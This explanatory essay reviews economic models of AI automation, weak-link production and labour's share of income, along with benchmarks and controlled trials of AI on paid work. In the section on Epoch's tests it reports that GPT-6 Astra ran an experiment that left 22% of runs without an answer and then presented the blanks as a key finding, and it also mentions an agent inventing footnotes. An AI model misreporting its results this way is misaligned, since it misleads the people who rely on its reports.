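In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers' long-run share of income depends on how many tasks people must still do. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve, and workers end up with all the income. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and the owners of capital get all the income. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth keeps accelerating, and capital's share of income settles at a little over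 a third. In the slow simulation, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number that is roughly

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

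and growth explodes if it is above 1. In the slow case it is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. At an automation rate of 2% instead of 1.7%, with the rest unchanged, it would be about 1.1. For the computer industry, where the rate is about 4%, it is about 2. Even in the slow case growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but the approach takes so long that nobody now alive would see it.

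### Jobs whose tasks multiply

The same idea applies inside a single job. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to describe production in which one failure ruins the whole product, so the qualities of the separate tasks multiply instead of adding up. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to workers who divide their time among several tasks.

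Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the job is the three qualities multiplied together. Spending two hours on each gives a value of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 1, half as well as the worker did. The worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the job is worth 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Using the machine therefore raises the value of the job, even though it does the task worse than the worker did.

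The machine has to be better to take over each additional task. Ignoring the costs of the machine and the worker, giving the machine a second task is worthwhile only if its quality is above 1.5. For the last task, its quality must be above 6, because by then the worker spends all six hours on that task.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise while automation is partial, and that exposure scores overstate job losses if they just add up the tasks AI can do. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once even when AI improves smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, give a related reason for sudden changes. AI can do several neighbouring steps without handing the work back to a person, so a small improvement that completes the chain can bring a large gain. In their model, a firm does not always assign each step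 to the person or AI with the comparative advantage in it.

Radiologists are the usual example of workers AI has not replaced. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they are paid more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. He contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because AI can do the whole job.

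That contrast also shows the weakness of the argument, since the protection ends when the last task is automated. Multiplication can also work against people. If machines do two tasks almost perfectly and a person gets the third right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds at most 90% of the time, and the employer has a strong reason to automate the third task. Albrecht, in Economic Forces, uses the same logic to argue that surgery and aviation will keep human supervisors because mistakes there are so damaging, but this holds only while the supervisors make fewer mistakes than the machine would make alone.

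### New tasks

The models discussed so far assume a fixed list of tasks. In 2018 and 2019, before his work on AGI, Restrepo set out a framework with Acemoglu in which technology automates old tasks, which lowers demand for labour, and creates new ones in which people have the advantage, which raises it. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which summarises their work, the outcome depends on whether innovators concentrate on automating old tasks or creating new ones.

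Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, divide technological change into five kinds, including automation and technology that lets less expert workers do expert work. They find that only technology that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers. They also think AI is often better suited to helping people than replacing them, because an automatic system has to be right nearly all the time and a helper does not (quoted in Conversable Economist). A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis without making one itself.

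The weakness is that nothing in the theory makes innovators choose new tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson worry that business habits favour automation, and they note that US corporate tax favours spending on machinery over spending on training. They want governments to push the other way, much as the United States used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Even if innovators did create new tasks, AI might learn them soon afterwards.

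New tasks are also hard to include in weak-link models. If output needs every task, adding another essential task spreads the same workers across more tasks and can lower output. Jones and Tonetti therefore leave new tasks out and count inventions as better ways of doing old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

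*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, presents a model in which workers can retrain and firms can redesign jobs, fitted to data on occupations exposed to AI. In a 20-year simulation, AI becomes 90% cheaper to adopt, occupations become nine times as exposed to it, and the data it learns from goes out of date 90% more slowly. Unemployment still stays below 6.5% in the long run, largely because people retrain. But the estimate of how well AI and workers complement each other is based on AI that firms have already used, and it might not hold for a system able to do a whole job.

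### Services people want from a person

Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw the wish for human company as some protection for jobs, and Restrepo's category of supplementary work leaves room for such jobs, although at low pay. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. He expects a growing "relational sector", where the person is part of what the customer is buying. It would include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts.

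Imas's main evidence is how spending changes as countries get richer. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. He cites a 2021 analysis by Diego Comin and two colleagues, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. Overall, US households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

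In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In another, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human but only 21% to the value of one made with AI. These experiments tested exclusive possessions, so they are weaker evidence about what a patient would pay for a human nurse.

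A preference for human work does not have to be strong to keep workers' share of income high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, shows this with an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work the person buys. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. But each extra machine-made good is worth less than the one before, and nobody can multiply the number of people. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

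Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero. Natural resources and unspoilt beaches will stay scarce too, so people could spend their money on those instead of on human services. His better objection is that customers have to spend time on a human service to get any value from it, and they could spend that time on something else. Rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would not take an Uber even if the ride were free. If machines offer much better ways to spend an evening, people may not want human performers at any price. The sector also starts small, since arts, entertainment and recreation together account for 1.1% of US GDP, and wages there for less than 0.6%.

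### Why firms employ people at all

Pedro Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, starts by asking why firms exist. A company could in principle buy all its work from contractors. Merchants in early industrial England did something like this when they sent wool to spinners and weavers at home and paid them by the piece. They could set a price per yard, but no contract could specify how to judge fibre or train a new worker. Factories took over partly because supervisors could handle these tasks as they came up.

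On this view, employment lets firms deal with problems that nobody has foreseen, which a contract for a particular task cannot do. The worker accepts fixed pay and agrees to take directions as those problems arise, and the employer carries the risk. Each side also knows things the other does not, such as how hard the worker is trying or whether the firm will keep its promises. Serôdio argues that greater intelligence does not solve this, because the missing information is private and the arrangement rests on trust. If so, AI would not end employment just by doing tasks more cheaply than people. It would also have to replace the arrangement that firms use to cope with surprises.

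Serôdio concedes that AI's better predictions could make contracts more complete. A bigger difficulty is that his argument explains why workers are employees better than it explains why firms need workers. A firm does not have to guess at its software's effort in the way it guesses at a worker's, and it can give the software new instructions whenever something unexpected happens. Some human owners and managers would still have to trust one another, but there might be very few of them. His argument is stronger as a reason to expect slow change, because firms would have to reorganise around AI before they could do without staff.

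### What the AI optimists dispute

People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years mostly accept the mathematics of weak links but dispute the inputs, chiefly the elasticity and the date when machines take over the last tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, was replying to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. His objections still apply to the later ones:

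- New ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas real inventors would go after the bottlenecks, because that is where the money is.
- The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.
- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- Its settings come from decades of data in which AI played almost no part, although AI may change how easily researchers find new ideas.

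Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Tom Davidson and colleagues have tried to model them. According to a literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on an investment blog, responds to a newer version of the model, with σ = 0.2. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for several more decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects machines to do better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, citing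 the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and recent progress in robot dexterity. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023.

The point about the data is fair. A steady 2% a year describes tractors, machine tools and spreadsheets, each of which did a few things, and it may not describe a system that can learn new tasks by itself. But METR measured work done on a computer, which doesn't include physical jobs such as rewiring a house. Jones's comparison is with self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If AI learned all office work tomorrow and no physical work, the table above would still apply. Output would rise by between 11% and 100% if a third or a half of the economy's tasks became free, for σ between 0.2 and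 0.5, and a larger rise would require robots.

The blogger does expect weak links after 2030, but mostly in things like energy supply. These would slow growth without helping workers, because a shortage raises the income of whoever supplies the scarce thing. If electricity is scarce but labour is not, the weak-link models give no reason to expect high wages.

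## Tests of AI systems on paid work

The argument over weak links depends partly on which tasks AI can already do. Researchers cannot learn this from a production function, so they have to test AI systems on the kind of work people do for pay and judge the results. The most expensive studies hire people to inspect hundreds of finished projects, while the cheapest collect opinions instead of running tests.

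### Exposure scores

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Raters judge each task, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks they count as exposed. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors had both people and the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. By that definition, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

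A task that takes half as long still needs a worker, so this score mixes replacing workers with helping them. Researchers at MIT Sloan separate tasks that a machine could take over from tasks where AI would help the person doing them. They put work that depends on empathy, presence, judgement, creativity or hope mostly in the second group. These classifications can go out of date quickly. Creativity's place in the second group already looks doubtful, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has rated more than sixty tasks in AI research from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them, and calls its list a first attempt.

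Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), a group at MIT that includes Neil Thompson, tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a government catalogue and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who work in the jobs involved. They found that AI's abilities mostly improve gradually across many tasks rather than suddenly on a few, which contrasts with recent work by METR. Gradual improvement gives workers more warning, but because it affects many tasks, it also leaves them fewer unaffected jobs to move to.

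### Single pieces of work

Another approach is to give an AI system and a professional the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) did this for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared the two results without knowing which came from the AI. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' quality of work, and their scores were rising roughly linearly over time.

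Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school pointed out in his One Useful Thing newsletter post *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that the models lost to the experts mainly because of poor formatting and failure to follow instructions exactly. He expected the next generation to beat the experts on average. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

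The newest results mostly rank models against one another. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of the more powerful Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a judge rates the finished work. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September, have no GDPval score. They list 50% on OpenAI's internal design tasks and 41% on its internal data science tasks, so the company still has tests that its models often fail.

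AI matched professionals on GDPval, but Epoch AI judged that its economic effects remained muted. The essay attributes this gap to how researchers build such tests. They want to run them quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with clear endpoints, while real work is messier. Mollick attributes the gap to GDPval measuring tasks rather than whole jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on whole projects instead. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought finished projects from freelancers who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform Upwork. They added some projects from other sources and, after filtering, had 240 in 23 categories, including game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis.

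Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version the professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633, which is about $22 per hour of work. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train AI systems on them.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators and subject experts then compare its version with the human one and grade it on a three-point scale:

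1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.
2. The AI's version meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's version is acceptable and better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so the graders judge each piece of work as a whole.

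In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. About 46% of the failures in that first round were below professional quality, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort, or 95 of the 230 private projects. Its table listed both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Mowshowitz reads the jump as proof that Fable 5.2 can handle work that was impossible before. The rise from about six projects to 95 in thirteen months supports that reading, and arguments that still rely on the 2.5% score are out of date.

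The automation rate counts a $50 job and a $5,000 job equally. For that reason Mazeika and colleagues also define "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer picks the cheapest successful option for each one:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) ÷ (sum of the human costs)

If AI completes only the $100 project in a bundle of three priced at $100, $300 and $600, the automation rate is 33%. If it does so at a cost of $5, the bundle's total cost falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. Because a few expensive projects account for much of the index's value, 41.3% of the projects could be worth much more or less than 41.3% of that value.

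### Epoch AI's own work

In the February essay, an Epoch AI researcher described giving AI agents three of his regular tasks. They built a working website for a complicated economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that, after about forty comments over two rounds, still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. When he asked an agent to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, it copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

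The group then turned this into a regular test. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each result by the share it met of the requirements Epoch applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

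Hong and colleagues count 65% of the results as failures, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of them if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which an editor who saw only the write-up might have believed.

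In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that AI may be unreliable at checking work.

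### How both results can be true

Fable 5.2 completed two-fifths of the freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If a set of 11 tasks like October's had been as easy for it as the freelance projects, it would have had a 58.7% chance of failing each task and about a 0.3% chance (0.587¹¹) of failing all of them.

This is partly because the tests use different standards. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the AI's work as being as good as one freelancer's version, while Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to come from its own staff. In the November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre to the level Epoch expects of a contractor but fell short of its standard for employees.

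Epoch's standard also requires a model to get every part of a task right, as in an O-ring job. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time. A model can therefore meet 82% of requirements on average but fully succeed on very few tasks, or none.

The tasks also differ, because a freelance brief comes with all the files and information needed to finish the job, whereas Epoch's tasks require the model to find the context itself. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks means the test will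 tend to show failures, so "none on any task" is weak evidence of how much of Epoch's work AI already does.

### AI companies' records of their own use

AI companies are large users of AI and have published some figures on its performance. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

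These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. Researchers learn what the agents are good at, which raises the success rate, but they also start to hand over harder tasks, which lowers it. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

According to Infobae's report on an October securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September post, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

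The weak-link models predict a gap like the one between 90% and 26%, but the 26% was rising very quickly. However, both companies are unusual employers because their staff know the tools better than almost anyone, their work happens on computers, and software tests catch many mistakes automatically.

### What the tests leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. AI is also making progress on physical tasks. Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube.

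The tests also start after somebody has decided what needs doing. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the projects, so they had already dealt with the client's changes of mind and missing files. In ordinary work, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job, as when a bookkeeper asks about payments that make no sense.

Mistakes in a test don't have the consequences they would have in paid work. While the Epoch researcher's agent was struggling with the footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Clients can refuse to pay a freelancer who makes a serious mistake, or sue her. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the firm that used it has to answer to its customers and may have to pay people to prevent another.

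Checking has a price even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a firm tries AI first and hires a freelancer at price H only if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, running it costs c and checking its work costs k, the firm expects to pay c + k + (1 − p)H. This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when

c + k < pH

For a $200 project and a success rate of 2.5%, running the AI and checking its work must together cost less than $5, which is unrealistic. At 41.3%, the limit is about $83. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. A long run that reads 5 million tokens and writes half a million would cost $60, leaving $23 for checking, or about an hour at the freelancers' average rate. This assumes that the checker spots every failure, and Astra's blank answers show how hard that can be. Experiments with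 human workers can measure whether checking takes less time than doing the work.

The last omission is whether anybody would buy the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval picks its occupations by their share of GDP, although many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their own test covers only fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. That choice helps show what AI companies can sell, but it makes the test a poor guide to the labour market, where most people do other work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Few employers spend that much on a person, so probably only firms whose staff are already very expensive could afford to copy OpenAI's way of working.

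## Controlled experiments on workers using AI

OpenAI's researchers probably get more done with $2,400 of AI a day than they would without it, but the company's records cannot show how much more. Measuring the difference would require the same people to do the same work both with and without AI. Experiments approximate this by comparing two similar groups, one with AI and one without.

In an ordinary firm, it is hard to compare workers who use AI with those who don't, because the keenest workers tend to take up new tools first and may already have been more productive. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which workers or tasks get the AI. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in results must come from the AI. However, each trial covers only one tool and one kind of work, usually for a short time. Models also change so fast that many trials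 test a system few people still use by the time the results appear.

### Customer support

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents who worked for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages rather than at random, and the study compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. This comparison is valid as long as the two groups' performance would have changed in the same way without the assistant.

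An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models read each chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

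Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI picked up the habits of the best agents and passed them on to the others. Agents kept some of these habits when the software broke down. They were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. But the best agents increasingly followed the suggestions too, although this made their chats slightly worse. If they stop writing their own replies, later versions of the AI will have less to learn from. The model by Farboodi and colleagues, in which ordinary work keeps supplying training data, leaves out this possibility.

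*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who had to contact the company again. AI also appeared to disrupt the routines of the best agents, which fits the earlier study.

### Software developers

Early experiments on programmers found large productivity gains. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises one in which developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster. The task was to write a very basic web server, something many programmers had done before and that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials of 4,867 developers in total at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed company.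 Those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%.

Counting finished tasks can mislead, because a developer with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) therefore timed developers on tasks they had defined in advance. METR, which also measures the length of tasks AI can complete, ran the study with 16 developers who had contributed to large, long-established open-source software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

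The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting time savings close to 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where programmers who knew a huge codebase very well had to meet strict quality standards. The trial is not good evidence about programmers in general, and it is now out of date even for this group.

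METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 and published it in February, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. METR considers both unreliable because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they feared being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without it.

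This kind of selection can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on four of them and 90% on the fifth. AI saves 26% of the time across all five. If the developer keeps the fifth task out of the study, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot tell by how much.

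Surveys are no substitute for controlled experiments. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down, although it studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

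One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, gave participants eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot does not show how either group compares with people working by hand. But if Opus 4.6 helped at all, the total speedup on this task is larger than 1.8 times, and the 2025 slowdown is very weak evidence about current tools.

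### Medicine, law and business problems

Clinicians have gained less from AI than programmers have, at least in the trials published so far. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers (health workers who diagnose and treat patients without a full medical degree) used electronic records with or without an AI assistant. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimate slightly favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. The assistant was safe, but treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for it to improve results.

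Older trials had doctors work through written cases. In one with 50 American physicians, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, those who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The way the AI presents its advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that a plain answer raised physicians' accuracy on radiology cases by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

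In earlier legal research, law students who had GPT-4 wrote drafts much faster, but the quality of their work hardly changed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant built for people who review default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who never responded to a claim, in this case over a debt. The assistant highlights passages and cites documents to support its answers. Reviewers who had it were both faster and more accurate, and this may be the first trial to find both gains on a legal task.

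The customer support study suggested that AI helps weaker workers most, and a large trial from August 2026 that wasn't limited to one firm found the same. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained the most. All of them then did another exercise without AI. Education made a difference again, and earlier AI use had narrowed this gap much less than the gap in the first task.

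But beginners do not always gain from using AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. The people who gained from the AI were those skilled at questioning it and checking its answers, while those who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. This helps explain an often-quoted 2023 result that consultants using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a problem that was beyond the model. Models can do far more now, but users still have to notice when a model can't do a task.

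### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Most of these trials compare workers who have AI with workers who do not. An employer could also use the AI without a worker. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested all three options. It measured differences in standard deviations, where a difference of 0.5 means that an average member of the better group beats about 69% of the other group.

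People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one experiment in the collection, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone on one task but not on another. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

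Nearly all the AI in that collection was of older kinds that classify or predict. The 2024 paper found small gains from people and AI working together on creative tasks, which could have been due to chance, and named generative AI as a promising place to look for more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and by October they had covered 420 papers. On average, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

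Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. The method also slightly disadvantages the pair, because it compares it with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and that score may be partly luck. A more important limit is that in over 95% of the older cases, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where the two handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no clear effect of dividing the work, but very few of its experiments tried it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as a hypothesis to test, since the studies that divided the work may also differ in other ways.

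### What the person has to add

This comparison bears directly on complementarity. Trials with and without AI measure whether the AI helps the worker, but a worker's job also depends on whether she helps the AI. A firm that cares only about money will pay for a person on a task as long as

value of the pair's work − value of the AI's work alone > cost of the person

The cost of the AI drops out because the firm pays it either way.

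Suppose a firm checks 20 items an hour, earns $10 for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and pays a checker $30 an hour. The first two rows below use the accuracy figures for hotel reviews and birds. The third assumes a hypothetical, better AI that gets 85% of the birds right alone and 92% with a person.

| Task | AI alone, per hour | Person with AI, per hour | Person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
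| Hotel reviews | $146 | $138 | −$8 |
| Birds | $146 | $180 | $34 |
| Birds, better AI | $170 | $184 | $14 |

In the first row, the firm should not use a checker even if she works for free. A trial without the AI-only group would have missed this, because her output rises from $110 alone to $138 with the AI, which makes the tool look like a great success. In the second row, she is barely worth her pay. In the third row, the pair does better than in the other two rows and still beats the AI alone, but she loses the work because she adds less than she costs.

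If every wrong answer also costs the firm $50, the person in the third row adds $84 an hour, enough for the firm to keep her. The hotel checker, who makes the results worse, would cost the firm $48 an hour on top of her pay.

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people gained most from AI where the AI was better than they were. A large gain for novices can therefore be a sign that their jobs are at risk, even though they are more productive. Nobody tested the customer support assistant without an agent, so we can't tell from that study whether the novices' gains were such a sign. In the trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors who used it, but the score did not count the work somebody had already done to examine the patients, question them and write up their answers.

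### From one worker to a whole firm

Even a perfect trial would not show what happens to jobs because, as with the town's bookkeepers, that depends on how much more work customers want once each worker gets more done. The customer support study followed agents at one firm and its subcontractors, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that it cannot show effects on employment or wages. They note that firms might hire more novices, who are now more productive, or might build AI that replaces them altogether.

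Trials also leave out price changes, for a similar reason. A few people get a tool that most of their competitors lack, and the pay for their work stays the same. Once everybody has the tool, competition may lower the price of the work, as it did for the bookkeeper's clients.

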